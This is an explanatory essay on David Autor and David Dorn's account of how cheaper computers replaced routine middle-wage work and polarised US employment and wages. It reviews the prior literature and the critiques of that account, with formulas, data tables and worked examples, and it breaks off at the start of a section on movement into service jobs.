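# Autor and Dorn on computers and the polarisation of US jobs and wages

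## Before 2009: rising wage inequality and the idea that computers replace routine tasks

Employment polarisation means that high-paid and low-paid occupations gain shares of employment while middle-paid occupations lose them. Wage polarisation means that pay grows faster at the top and bottom than in the middle. Both appeared in the United States late in the twentieth century, and in 2013 the economists David Autor and David Dorn offered a single explanation for them. Computers had become very cheap and had taken over routine work such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, which mostly paid middling wages. Workers without a college education moved into low-paid service jobs that computers could not do, such as cleaning, food service and home care. On Autor and Dorn's account, demand for these services was strong enough to raise pay even as more people took these jobs.

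Autor and Dorn were contributing to a long debate about why American wages had become so unequal. Economists studying the role of technology usually divided workers into those with a college education and those without.

### The two-group model

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, used 25 years of data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's household survey of work and pay. They sorted about 1.4 million workers into 320 groups by sex, schooling and experience. The college premium, the pay of college graduates relative to that of high school graduates, rose in the 1960s, fell in the 1970s and rose sharply after 1979. Among workers in their first five years of experience, college graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times in 1979 and 1.82 times in 1987.

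Over the same years, graduates' share of all hours worked doubled, from 13.0 per cent in 1963 to 26.3 per cent in 1987. If employers' demand had not changed, the groups that grew fastest should have seen their relative wages fall. Katz and Murphy tested this across 64 groups by multiplying each group's change in relative wage by its change in relative supply and adding up the products. The sum cannot be positive if demand is stable. It was negative in five of the six comparisons among periods centred on 1965 to 1980, but positive in every comparison with the mid-1980s, so demand must have shifted towards graduates.

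The size of the shift in relative demand for college workers depends on how easily employers can substitute between college and high school workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two groups employed for each 1 per cent change in their relative pay. Suppose a firm has 100 workers of each kind, and college pay rises by 10 per cent relative to high school pay. If the elasticity is 0.5, the firm ends with about 95 college workers for every 100 high school workers, and graduates receive a larger share of the wage bill than before. If the elasticity is 1.41, it ends with about 87, and graduates receive a smaller share. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the fall in the relative number of graduates offsets the rise in their relative pay, and their share does not change.

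The same figure, read the other way, gives the effect of supply on pay. Katz and Murphy wrote it as

log(W) = (1/σ) × [D − log(S)]

where W is the college wage relative to the high school wage, S is the supply of college labour relative to high school labour, D stands for relative demand, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose relative supply rises by 10 log points (a log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, or about one per cent for small changes) and demand does not move. The premium then falls by 20 log points if σ is 0.5, and by 7 if σ is 1.41.

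Katz and Murphy assumed that demand grew at a steady rate and fitted the equation to the 25 years. They estimated that σ was 1.41 and that demand for college workers grew by about 4.5 per cent a year, roughly as fast as supply over the whole period. If demand grew steadily, the swings in the premium came mostly from changes in how fast supply grew. The number of graduates grew unusually fast in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and more slowly in the 1980s, when it rose.

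The equation accounts for about half the variation in the premium, fits badly around 1980 and includes no measure of technology. Katz and Murphy called themselves "somewhat skeptical" of elasticities estimated from 25 observations that were not independent. Shifts of employment between industries and occupations explained about a third of the trend in demand. Most of the growth in demand took place within detailed sectors, and Katz and Murphy thought it likely that this part reflected skill-biased technological change, which raises the demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones.

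In a model of this kind, the pay scale has a single dimension. Every worker supplies some mixture of college-type and high-school-type labour, and people higher up the scale supply more of the college type. Katz and Murphy, for example, counted a worker with some college as 0.69 of a high school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate, and a high school dropout as 0.93 of a high school graduate plus a slightly negative fraction of a college graduate. When technology raises the price of college labour, college graduates gain most, people with some college gain a little, and dropouts gain nothing.

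Two measures track wage inequality in the upper and lower halves of the distribution. The 90/50 gap is the difference in log wages between the 90th percentile and the median, and the 50/10 gap is the difference between the median and the 10th percentile. Rising demand for skill should widen both gaps, while a large increase in new graduates should narrow them. This supply-and-demand model does not readily explain why one gap would widen while the other stayed the same.

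### What happened after 1987

The prediction held up well until 1987. Katz and Murphy found that wages had spread out fairly evenly across all percentiles. *The Polarization of the U.S. Labor Market*, a short 2006 paper by Autor, Katz and Kearney, tracked hourly wages from 1973 to 2004. Between 1979 and 1987, the gap between the 90th and 50th percentiles (90/50) and the gap between the 50th and 10th (50/10) both widened, by a combined 21 log points. After 1987 the 90/50 gap kept rising steadily, while the 50/10 gap stopped growing and had shrunk by four log points by 2004. The same pattern appeared for men and women separately and in the weekly pay of full-time workers. From 1988 to 2004, real wages grew fastest in the top quarter of the distribution, and faster in the bottom quarter than in the two middle quarters.

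The college premium also grew more slowly from the early 1990s. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, points out that the scholars associated with the two-group explanation themselves noted that it failed on both counts.

Some economists concluded that technology had never been the main cause of rising wage inequality. David Card and John DiNardo, and separately Thomas Lemieux, saw the surge of the 1980s as a single episode caused mainly by institutions, particularly a large fall in the real value of the minimum wage. On this view, much of the later rise came from changes in the makeup of the workforce, because wages vary more within some groups of workers than others. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2005) called this position "revisionist" and reassessed it in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*.

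Their 2006 paper argues that the minimum wage cannot be the full explanation. The fall in its real value fits changes in the lower half of the wage distribution well up to 1987. But a lower minimum makes low-paid workers cheaper to hire, so low-wage jobs should have grown as a share of employment in the 1980s, and their share fell. When pay and employment fall together in the same jobs, it suggests that demand for those jobs has weakened. This did not explain what kind of shift in demand could hurt low-paid workers in the 1980s but not in the 1990s.

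### Routine, abstract and manual tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that "skill-biased change" described the correlation between computers and educated workers without explaining its cause. Their own explanation started from the fact that computers carry out stored instructions quickly and exactly. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules.

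Machines that follow programmed instructions long predate computers. An early example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. Since then, the real price of computing has fallen more than a trillion-fold. Computers also process symbols, so they can do clerical work as well as repeat a movement, whereas earlier office technology increased the demand for clerks.

Computers could not take over tasks whose rules nobody could state. Autor and colleagues took this point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can tell. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but at the time no one could explain how in a form a program could use. The same was true of devising a hypothesis or persuading a client.

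Autor, Levy and Murnane sorted work by whether it was routine and whether it was mental or physical. Autor, Katz and Kearney later reduced this to three types of task. Routine tasks, mental or physical, follow set procedures, and computers replace the people who do them. Abstract tasks require problem-solving, creativity or coordination, and computers make the people who do them more productive, for example by letting a lawyer search every relevant case. Manual tasks require moving through varied settings or dealing flexibly with people, and computers neither replace the people who do them nor help them much.

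Routine jobs tend to sit in the middle of the pay scale, as bookkeeping does between management and cleaning. Bookkeeping takes schooling, accuracy and skill with numbers, and enough people lack these that it pays better than cleaning. But it is well suited to a computer program because it consists largely of posting and totalling entries by fixed rules. A manager has to decide what to do when the accounts look wrong and then get other people to do it. Few people can do that well, so management pays best, and cheap, prompt accounts improve the manager's decisions. Cleaning pays little because it uses abilities that almost every adult has, but a machine doing the same job would have to recognise a coffee cup, judge whether it was rubbish and find its way round the furniture. The jobs rank differently by pay and by ease of programming because pay depends on how scarce an ability is among people,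 while programming a task depends on whether anyone can write down the rules. The match between task types and pay levels is only approximate, and Autor, Katz and Kearney present it that way.

The formal model of 2003 is small. Output is

Q = (L + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where L is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work. Because L and C are simply added together, a unit of computer capital does exactly what a unit of routine labour does, and the wage for that unit of routine labour cannot exceed the price of the computer. The elasticity of substitution between routine and nonroutine input is 1, so cheap routine input does not make nonroutine workers redundant. It raises what each of them can produce.

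If the price of computers falls by 10 log points and β is one half, the routine wage also falls by 10 log points and the nonroutine wage rises by 10. Workers who were nearly as good at nonroutine work as at routine work switch to it. Firms use more routine input, and computers supply all of the increase.

### How Autor, Levy and Murnane tested it

To measure what people do at work, they used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which Department of Labor examiners had scored more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 characteristics. They chose five of the scores to represent types of task, matched them to workers in the census and the Current Population Survey from 1960 to 1998, and converted each score to a centile of the 1960 ranking, so the average for every task in 1960 is 50. The table shows how much these averages changed from 1970 to 1998 because employment shifted between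 occupations, with each occupation's task scores fixed at their 1977 values.

| Type of task | Score used to measure it | Change, 1970 to 1998 (centiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, analytic | Mathematics required | +6.8 |
| Abstract, interactive | Direction, control and planning | +11.5 |
| Routine, mental | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine, physical | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |
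| Manual | Eye, hand and foot coordination | −4.9 |

Both kinds of routine work had grown in the 1960s, so their later declines were a reversal. Non-routine manual work had been shrinking since 1960, fastest in the 1960s. Autor and colleagues did not count this as evidence for or against their theory, which linked such work only weakly to computers.

Trends alone cannot show that computers were responsible, so most of the paper compares 140 industries. Those with more routine work in 1960 later took up computers faster. An industry whose routine share of tasks was 10 percentage points higher than another's ranked, on average, about 19 places higher out of 100 in computer use by 1997. The relationship is statistically significant, but the 1960 routine share explains only a tenth of the variation in computer use.

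Industries where computer use spread faster also cut routine work more. In the 1990s, the spread of computers accounts for a fall of about 3.4 centiles a decade in routine mental work within the average industry, compared with an actual fall of 3.6. In the 1960s, when few workplaces had computers, the same regression shows no significant relationship for any of the four tasks tested, which suggests that the industries that later computerised had not already been cutting routine work.

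Autor and colleagues repeated the analysis within each level of schooling, because the shift could have occurred if computerising firms were hiring more college graduates, who do less routine work anyway. Among high school graduates and people with some college, work shifted from routine to abstract tasks in the industries that took up computers, and the spread of computers accounted for the whole shift. For dropouts and college graduates, the estimates were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

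The tasks within occupations changed too. The government's careers handbook for 1976 described secretaries who typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers; by 2000 they were training new staff and doing research on the internet. Using the examiners' new scores from 1991, Autor and colleagues found that occupations where computer use grew most had lost more routine mental work since 1977, but they found no such link for routine physical work.

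The choice of scores is a weak point. Finger dexterity is an odd measure of repetitive physical work, and some highly skilled trades also involve working to set tolerances. When Autor and colleagues replaced each score with a composite of several related ones, most of the estimated effects kept the same sign. But the link between computers and the decline of routine mental work was then significant only in the 1990s, and computers were linked to interactive work in the 1960s, when the theory implies no link. They conceded that the choice of variables matters.

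They also estimated how much of the rising demand for college workers could be explained by the task changes they attribute to computers. The abstract gives 60 per cent for 1970 to 1998, but the calculations in the body of the paper cover a wider range. The task changes explain 20 to 25 per cent over those years if only movement between occupations is counted, and 60 to 90 per cent for 1980 to 1998 if changes within occupations are included. Autor and colleagues describe the exercise as illustrative. Both calculations treat the spread of computers as external to firms' decisions, although firms choose their computers and staff together, and the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

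### The first findings of polarisation

The 2003 paper was about the demand for graduates, and its formal model left out manual work. Goos and Manning (2004), in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, worked out what its theory implied for the worst-paid jobs. If technology simply favours skill, these jobs should be shrinking fastest, but if it replaces routine tasks, the losses should fall in the middle of the pay scale and the worst-paid jobs should hold or increase their share. The two theories make the same prediction about managers but different ones about cleaners, so economists can test them by looking at low-paid employment.

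In the published version of their paper, *Lousy and lovely jobs* (2007), Goos and Manning reported that employment shares in Britain had risen since 1975 in both the highest-wage and the lowest-wage occupations. They judged the routine-task theory the better explanation, but allowed that other factors might matter. They also calculated that the changed mix of jobs could account for half of the rise in Britain's 90/50 wage gap and a third of the rise in its 50/10 gap. Jobs had therefore polarised while inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution was still rising, which shows that employment can polarise without wages doing so.

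*Changes in Unemployment and Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu, 1999) had already found, using fairly broad groupings of industry and occupation, that the US job mix polarised between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, but it offered a different theory. In its model, firms choose what kind of job to create before they look for someone to fill it. When skilled workers are few and not much more productive than the rest, a firm does best to create one kind of job and hire any worker for it. Once skilled workers become common enough, or productive enough, the mix of jobs changes, and inequality and unemployment both rise. Because this theory does not depend on any particular account of what computers do, a decline in middle-wage jobs does not by itself prove that the computerisation of routine tasks was the cause.

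In a 2006 paper, Autor, Katz and Kearney ranked detailed US occupations by the average schooling of their workers in 1980 and plotted the change in each one's share of total hours. In the 1980s the line sloped upwards almost all the way, so occupations with less educated workers generally did worse. In the 1990s it was a lopsided U, with the fastest growth at the top, the slowest in the middle and modest growth at the bottom. Ranking by median wage gave much the same result. They also extended the task data to 2002 and found that routine work declined faster in the 1990s than before, while manual work stopped shrinking after decades of decline.

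Together with the wage figures, this is fairly strong evidence of a shift in demand. In the 1980s, pay and employment both did worse lower down the scale, and in the 1990s both did worst in the middle. If a change in the supply of workers had been the main cause, pay should have fallen where employment grew. The evidence that computers caused the shift is weaker. Autor, Katz and Kearney noted that the same information technology also helped firms send routine work abroad. After 2013, other economists disputed whether the change in jobs explained the change in wages at all.

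Europe was a useful comparison because its countries had access to the same technology, but wages in most of them had not moved as they had in Britain and the United States. In *Explaining Job Polarization in Europe*, Goos, Manning and Salomons examined 16 countries using labour force surveys for 1993 to 2006. Managers, professionals and low-paid personal service workers made up a growing share of employment, while the share of manufacturing workers and routine office staff in the middle fell. The three economists estimated the separate effects of technology, globalisation, institutions and product demand, and found that the replacement of routine work mattered most. They later extended the finding to 2010 in *Explaining Job Polarization*, with offshoring as the second cause in their framework.

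Wages at the bottom were harder to explain than employment. Autor, Katz and Kearney added manual work to the 2003 model, so that output depended on abstract, routine and manual input. College workers do the abstract tasks, and high school workers choose between routine and manual ones. When computers get cheaper, the routine wage falls, and the high school workers with the least talent for routine work are the first to move to manual jobs. Cheaper routine input tends to raise manual workers' pay by making them more productive, but competition from displaced clerks and machine operators tends to lower it. In the model, the gap between abstract and routine pay always widens, while the gap between routine and manual pay per unit of work always narrows. However, the workers who stay in routine jobs are the ones best at them, so the wages they actually earn can move either way, and inequality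 in the lower half of the wage distribution can rise or fall.

They suggested that the American economy had passed through two stages. At first, displaced workers crowded into manual jobs and held down wages there. Once computers had taken over all the routine work, the crowding would end and manual wages could rise. This matches the order of events in the 1980s and 1990s, but the second stage begins only when nobody does routine work any more, and in the 1990s millions of Americans still did. The model is also hard to refute with wage data, because it allows the gap between middle and low wages to move either way. It did not explain why people would want more of the services that low-paid workers provide. Autor and Dorn took up the growth of service occupations.

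## What Autor and Dorn found in US jobs and wages, 1980 to 2005

Autor and Dorn (2012) open with two roughly U-shaped graphs covering 1980 to 2005, one of employment and one of wages. They released this near-final text in December 2012, and the *American Economic Review* published the paper in August 2013. They had first made the argument in a July 2009 working paper, *Inequality and Specialization* (2009), which they revised in 2010 and renamed *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs*.

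### How Autor and Dorn drew the graphs

Autor and Dorn used data from the 1980 census and the 2005 American Community Survey, a smaller yearly survey by the Census Bureau. They sorted people aged 18 to 64 who had worked in the previous year into 318 occupations covering all non-farm employment. Each person's hourly wage was their yearly wage and salary income divided by hours worked. Autor and Dorn measured employment in hours, so a half-time job counts half as much as a full-time one.

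They then ranked the occupations by average log wage in 1980 and divided the ranking into 100 skill percentiles, each with 1 per cent of that year's employment. "Skill" here means only pay in 1980. An occupation keeps its 1980 place even if its pay later changes, so the graphs follow the same jobs throughout.

The employment graph plots the change in each percentile's share of all hours worked. Suppose a percentile consists of two occupations, each with 0.5 per cent of hours in 1980. If one grows to 0.8 per cent by 2005 and the other shrinks to 0.4, the percentile's share rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, and the graph shows +0.2. The shares add up to 100 per cent in both years, so when one percentile's share rises, the share of at least one other must fall. The wage graph uses the same ranking and plots the change in each percentile's average real log wage.

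The last step is to smooth the data with a locally weighted regression, which replaces each point with a value fitted to the points around it, giving the most weight to the nearest. In the 2010 version, Autor and Dorn reported that ranking occupations by schooling, or by pay in a different year, gave very similar curves.

Employment shares grew quickly in the top half of the ranking, fell in the quarter just below the median and rose sharply in the bottom quarter. On the wage graph, the smoothed curve is above zero throughout. Pay rose most at the top, modestly at the bottom and least towards the median, so the U is very lopsided.

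Autor and Dorn plotted wages by occupation, whereas Autor, Katz and Kearney had plotted them by each worker's place in the wage distribution. Plotting by occupation makes Autor and Dorn's two graphs directly comparable but leaves out any change in the spread of pay within an occupation. A U-shape on their wage graph therefore does not mean that the lowest-paid tenth of workers gained on the median worker.

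### What smoothing hides

A smoothed curve does not show how far individual points lie from it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Are the job polarization data robust?* (2013) shows the separate points for 1989 to 2000, the period that fits polarisation best. Under polarisation, employment should have grown in the bottom and top percentiles and shrunk in the middle. But it shrank in 12 of the bottom 33 percentiles and 8 of the top 33, and grew in 8 of the middle 34. A simple curve fitted to the points accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation.

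In a draft called *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) reproduced Autor and Dorn's employment graph with Current Population Survey data for 1979 to 2005. Their smoothed curve was also U-shaped, but it captured only about 11 per cent of the variation, and at the bottom only the lowest-paid tenth of jobs gained share. In the final version of their paper, *Don't Blame the Robots* (2013), the curves for shorter periods captured 21 per cent of the variation for 1979 to 1989, 17 per cent for 1989 to 2000 and 4 per cent for 2000 to 2007.

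The U can be a real average pattern even though the curve fits the data poorly, because occupations grow and shrink for many reasons unrelated to their pay. When Mishel and colleagues fitted a plain quadratic curve, the upward bend was statistically significant in the 1980s and the 1990s, but not after 2000. Still, an occupation's pay in 1980 only weakly predicted whether it would grow, and small differences in shape between two such curves may well be noise.

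### Jobs and pay by occupation group

Autor and Dorn also sorted all employment, including farm work, into six broad groups. In the table, the 1980 wage is in 2004 dollars. It is the average log wage converted back into dollars, which is somewhat lower than an ordinary average.

| Occupation group | Hourly wage, 1980 | Share of hours, 1980 (%) | Share of hours, 2005 (%) | Change in share (points) | Change in real wage (log points) |
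|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals, technicians, finance, public safety | $17.0 | 31.6 | 40.9 | +9.3 | +31 |
| Production and craft | $15.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | −1.8 | −3 |
| Transport, construction, mechanics, mining, farming | $13.6 | 21.6 | 18.2 | −3.4 | +2 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | $11.9 | 9.9 | 4.6 | −5.3 | +6 |
| Clerical and retail sales | $11.2 | 22.2 | 20.4 | −1.8 | +18 |
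| Service occupations | $8.2 | 9.9 | 12.9 | +3.0 | +16 |

The best-paid and worst-paid occupational groups each increased their share of employment by about 30 per cent, while the four groups in between all lost share. Machine operators and assemblers lost more than half of theirs. Clerical and retail sales workers lost much less, although bookkeeping and other office routines are standard examples of work that computers can do.

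The growth of service occupations after 1980 reversed an earlier decline. Their share of hours was 10.7 per cent in both 1950 and 1970, then slipped to 9.9 per cent by 1980. Machine operators' share fell both before and after 1980. Its drop in the 1970s, from 13.2 to 9.9 per cent, was bigger than in the 1980s or the 1990s. Because that drop came before desktop computers had reached most workplaces, cheap computers cannot be the whole reason for the decline of factory work.

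Pay in service jobs rose by 16 log points while pay in the other manual groups barely changed. Service workers' pay rose from about 68 per cent of machine operators' pay to about 76 per cent. Service employment rose too, which suggests that demand for service work was growing. But clerical and retail pay rose by 18 log points even as employment in that group shrank. Autor and Dorn found the same puzzle when they compared local labour markets.

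Service workers' pay also fell from about 48 per cent of the top group's pay to about 41 per cent. Their gains look large mainly because pay in the manual trades stagnated. Real service wages rose by about 21 log points a decade between 1950 and 1980, and by 6 a decade afterwards.

Some of the 16 log point rise in service pay probably came from a change in who did the work. Among noncollege workers, service pay rose by only 11 log points, according to a passage from Autor and Dorn quoted in *Don't Blame the Robots*. The same paper reports that the share of service workers with more than a high school education grew from 30 per cent in 1979 to 43 per cent in 2007.

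The share of noncollege workers' hours spent in service jobs rose from 12.9 per cent in 1980 to 19.8 per cent in 2005, an increase of 53 per cent. This share can rise even if the number of service jobs does not. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers are noncollege and 8 of those 60, or about 13 per cent, work in services. If more people go to college and the noncollege group shrinks to 40, the same 8 service workers make up 20 per cent of it.

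Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz separated these effects. In their data, workers with no more than a high school education fell from 58.4 per cent of the workforce in 1979 to 42.4 per cent in 1999, and growth in service jobs accounted for only about 30 per cent of the rise in the noncollege figure over those years. The same calculation with Autor and Dorn's numbers for 1980 to 2005 gives about 60 per cent, partly because service jobs grew quickly after 2000. The rise from 9.9 to 12.9 per cent of all hours is the better measure of how much low-paid service work the economy added.

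Some other published figures for service occupations are higher. In the 2009 and 2010 versions of the paper, their share of all hours rises from 11.0 to 14.3 per cent, because those versions use a broader census category that includes police and firefighters. Counting jobs instead of hours also gives a higher share, since so many service jobs are part-time. By one such count, service occupations made up nearly a fifth of all jobs in 2004. The service sector is much larger. It includes hospitals, estate agencies and many other businesses, and made up 83 per cent of non-farm employment in 2005.

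### Decade by decade

The curve for 1980 to 2005 combines decades with quite different patterns. In the 2009 version, Autor and Dorn plotted the 1980s and 1990s separately and found, as Autor, Katz and Kearney did, that the lowest-paid occupations lost share in the 1980s and the U appeared only in the 1990s. But Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz also found a slight U in the 1980s when they used the Current Population Survey and adjusted for a change in occupation codes.

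Low-paid work was shrinking in the 1980s, yet Autor and Dorn date the growth of low-paid service jobs from 1980. To resolve this apparent conflict, they followed the occupations that had made up the lowest-paid fifth of employment in 1980. Service occupations accounted for 47 per cent of the work in that fifth, and other low-paid jobs made up the rest.

Service jobs and other low-paid jobs both lost share in the 1970s. After 1980 service jobs grew, and faster in each successive period, while the other low-paid jobs kept shrinking. Low-paid employment as a whole fell in the 1980s, because the losses were larger than the gains, and rose from the 1990s as the gains overtook them.

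Autor and Dorn's percentages imply that this whole group of jobs grew only slightly, from a fifth of employment to about 21 per cent in 2005. Service occupations made up 55 per cent of the group's work by then. *Don't Blame the Robots* reports, however, that in the Current Population Survey the lowest-paid fifth shrank slightly between 1979 and 2007, from 21.1 to 20.0 per cent of hours. That estimate too depends on how one deals with changes in occupation codes. In both sets of data, service jobs replaced other low-paid jobs.

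Service pay grew most in the 1990s, while service employment grew fastest after 2000, when pay was nearly flat. The service share of hours worked across all occupations rose by 0.6 percentage points in the 1980s, 1.1 in the 1990s and 1.3 in the five years to 2005. Real service wages rose by 4, 10 and 2 log points in the same periods.

### Holding service jobs and service pay at their 1980 levels

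To see how much service occupations contributed to the two U-shapes, Autor and Dorn redrew each graph as if these occupations had not changed since 1980.

For employment, Autor and Dorn reweighted the people in the 2005 survey so that service occupations had the same share of hours as in 1980. The weights depended only on whether a person worked in a service occupation. With the shares in the table, each service worker counts as about 0.77 of a worker (9.9 divided by 12.9) and everyone else as about 1.03. Reweighting made the upturn at the bottom of the employment curve much smaller. In the 2009 version, where they did this for each decade, most of the upturn in the 1990s disappeared, and the losses at the bottom in the 1980s became steeper.

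The exercise shows that the growth at the bottom was in service work rather than in low-paid factory or farm-related jobs. But 92 per cent of service employment was in the lowest-paid fifth in 1980, so removing its growth was bound to lower that end of the curve. The reweighting also spreads the removed hours over all other occupations in proportion to their size. Nearly half go to managers, professionals and others in the top group, where few cleaners or home health aides could have found work. If the service workers had taken other low-paid jobs instead, the bottom of the curve would still have turned up.

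For wages, Autor and Dorn set real growth in service pay to zero and left all other pay as it was. The upturn at the bottom again became much smaller. Earlier versions had given service workers the average wage growth of production workers, operators and labourers. The note under the 2012 chart still describes that method, although the chart's label gives zero growth. The choice can make only a little difference, because average pay in those groups rose by no more than about 4 log points in 25 years.

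Neither calculation allows jobs and pay to affect each other. If there had been fewer service jobs, displaced factory and office workers would have competed for other work and might have lowered pay there. The calculations also don't identify why service work grew. In 2009 Autor and Dorn called this growth a "single, proximate cause" of the change at the bottom, but a proximate cause is only the immediate one, so the growth itself still needs explaining. Households might have bought more services because they were richer, or because they had less time to cook and clean, whether or not computers had displaced anyone.

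## The 2013 model: how cheaper computers can move workers into service jobs

Autor and Dorn argued that cheaper computers alone could have caused the growth in service work. They modelled an economy in which only the price of computers changes. As that price falls, noncollege workers earn less from routine work relative to other jobs. Cheaper computers also make most other products more plentiful, so people are willing to pay more for services that computers cannot supply.

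### Goods, services and computers

The economy has two sectors. Services are what service occupations provide, such as haircuts, cleaning and restaurant meals. The other sector is called "goods", but it covers everything else, including banking and higher education. Its output is

Yg = La^(1−β) × [(αr × Lr)^μ + (αk × K)^μ]^(β/μ)

where La is abstract labour, Lr is routine labour, K is computers, and αr and αk are constants for how productive routine workers and computers are. The square bracket combines the routine work done by people and by machines into a single routine input.

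The weight of routine input in making goods is β, which lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, a rise of 10 log points in routine input raises goods output by 8 log points. In the 2003 model, β was the weight of nonroutine work. The elasticity of substitution between abstract labour and routine input is 1, as it was between nonroutine and routine input in 2003. Abstract workers therefore always receive a share 1 − β of the value of goods output.

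The other exponent, μ, also lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily computers can replace routine workers. The elasticity of substitution between the two is 1/(1 − μ), which is 1.25 if μ is 0.2 and 5 if μ is 0.8. In the 2003 model, the two were perfect substitutes, which corresponds to μ = 1. Because μ is below 1 in the 2013 model, a few routine workers remain useful even when there are many computers.

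Services need only manual labour, and one unit of labour yields one unit of service. Computers get cheaper at a constant rate, for reasons outside the model. At a rate of 0.1, the price falls by about 10 per cent a period and reaches a tenth of its starting level after 23 periods. Computers also wear out completely within each period. This is unrealistic, but it means firms decide again each period how many to buy, and each period can be solved separately.

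All consumers have the same tastes, and they want both goods and services. The elasticity of substitution between the two is σ (Katz and Murphy used the same letter for the elasticity between college and high school workers). When services become more expensive relative to goods, their share of spending rises if σ is below 1, falls if σ is above 1 and stays the same if σ is 1.

In the model, richer people buy the same mix of goods and services as poorer people, and nobody can cook or clean at home instead of paying someone else to do it. Growth in services therefore cannot come from households being richer or busier. Autor and Dorn excluded both influences to show that uneven technical progress could produce polarisation without them.

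### Baumol's unbalanced growth

The idea that services gain workers because other things become easier to make goes back to the 1960s. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour keeps rising and those where it can rise only now and then. His extreme example was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour however productive manufacturing becomes. If wages rise together in both sectors, the cost of the concert relative to manufactured goods rises without limit. If manufacturing productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, that relative cost doubles in about 35 years.

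The effect on jobs depends on what people buy. If they keep buying services and goods in the same ratio, workers have to move into services. An economy that starts with half its workers in each sector will have two thirds of them in services once productivity in goods has doubled. If buyers instead spend a constant share of their money on each, no workers move, and the output of services falls relative to that of goods. Baumol expected some services to shrink into luxury trades, such as restaurants serving true haute cuisine, and noted that large houses that took a lot of labour to run had nearly disappeared.

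Autor and Dorn kept Baumol's two sectors but changed the form of technical progress. In Baumol's model, workers in the progressive sector become more productive, and everyone earns the same wage. In Autor and Dorn's, computers take over one kind of work, and wages for different kinds of work can diverge. When σ is 1, no workers move between sectors in Baumol's model, but in Autor and Dorn's they move into services because a growing share of the money spent on goods pays for computers rather than routine workers.

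Autor and Dorn credit a closer forerunner, Weiss's *Skill-biased technological change* (2004). In that model, some goods benefit little from new technology and take a lot of unskilled labour to make. If people want these goods alongside the ones that are getting cheaper, their relative price rises and unskilled workers gain. Weiss used this to explain why wage inequality rose in the 1980s and then levelled off. The model has only two factors of production, so it doesn't treat middle-paid routine work separately.

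### Which workers move, and how selection hides the fall in demand

Autor and Dorn's model has equal numbers of high-skill and low-skill workers. As in the 2006 model, high-skill workers do abstract work, and low-skill workers choose between routine and manual work.

All low-skill workers are equally good at manual work and would earn the same wage for it, wm. They differ in how good they are at routine work. A worker with routine skill η produces η units of it and earns η × wr, where wr is the pay for one unit. Workers choose routine jobs if they would earn at least wm, so the cut-off skill, h, is wm divided by wr. Workers with less skill than h go into services.

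To get exact numbers, Autor and Dorn assumed that routine skill follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Most workers then have modest routine skill and a few have a great deal. The proportion with skill above any level x is exp(−x), which gives

share of low-skill workers in services = 1 − exp(−h)

routine labour supplied = (1 + h) × exp(−h)

The second formula multiplies the proportion of workers above the cut-off by their average skill. In an exponential distribution with an average of 1, workers above any cut-off h are on average 1 unit above it, so their average skill is 1 + h.

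Suppose cheaper computers raise h from 0.5 to 1.

| | h = 0.5 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill workers in services | 39% | 63% |
| Low-skill workers in routine jobs | 61% | 37% |
| Average routine skill of those in routine jobs | 1.5 | 2 |
| Routine labour supplied | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Manual wage relative to pay for one unit of routine skill | 1/2 | 1 |
| Manual wage relative to average pay in routine jobs | 1/3 | 1/2 |

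The workers who leave routine jobs are the least skilled at them, so the number of routine workers falls by 39 per cent but total routine labour falls by only 19 per cent. The manual wage doubles relative to the pay for a unit of routine skill. A wage survey would show a smaller rise, from a third of average routine pay to a half, because it records what workers earn rather than pay per unit of skill.

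If the manual wage has not changed, the pay for a unit of routine skill has halved, but average pay in routine jobs has fallen by only a third because the remaining workers are more skilled. Average pay therefore understates the fall in demand. The same effect keeps service workers at the bottom of the low-skill pay scale. The manual wage is h/(1 + h) of average routine pay, a fraction that is always below 1.

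The example shows the direction of the effect, but its numbers are not realistic. In 1980, service jobs accounted for 12.9 per cent of noncollege workers' hours. With that share, the formula gives an h of about 0.14 and a manual wage of about an eighth of average routine pay, but service workers actually earned about two thirds as much as machine operators. Autor and Dorn chose the exponential distribution because it makes the equations solvable, and their long-run results do not depend on it.

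Later work supports the selection effect. Böhm (2020), in *The price of polarization*, estimated the price of each kind of task, meaning the pay for a unit of skill in it, separately from who was doing the job. The method uses people's measured talents, since a rise in the price of manual work should make pay grow faster for people whose talents tend to lead them into it. Among American men, Böhm found that the prices of abstract and manual tasks rose relative to those of routine tasks in the 1990s and 2000s.

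Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran (2024), in *Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality*, found that in every occupation, people entering or leaving earn less than those who stay. Low-paid newcomers therefore pull down average pay in a growing occupation, while the loss of low-paid workers pushes it up in a shrinking one. After correcting for this, they found that the price of skill rose more in occupations where employment grew more, a pattern the uncorrected wages did not show. In Autor and Dorn's model, who enters and leaves affects average pay only in routine work, because everyone is equally good at manual work.

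Selection might also explain part of the puzzling rise in clerical and retail pay, but at most about half of the 18 log points if the only change was that the weakest workers left. The group's share of hours fell by 8 per cent, so even if the leavers had earned nothing, their departure would have raised average pay by only about 9 per cent.

### When workers move into services

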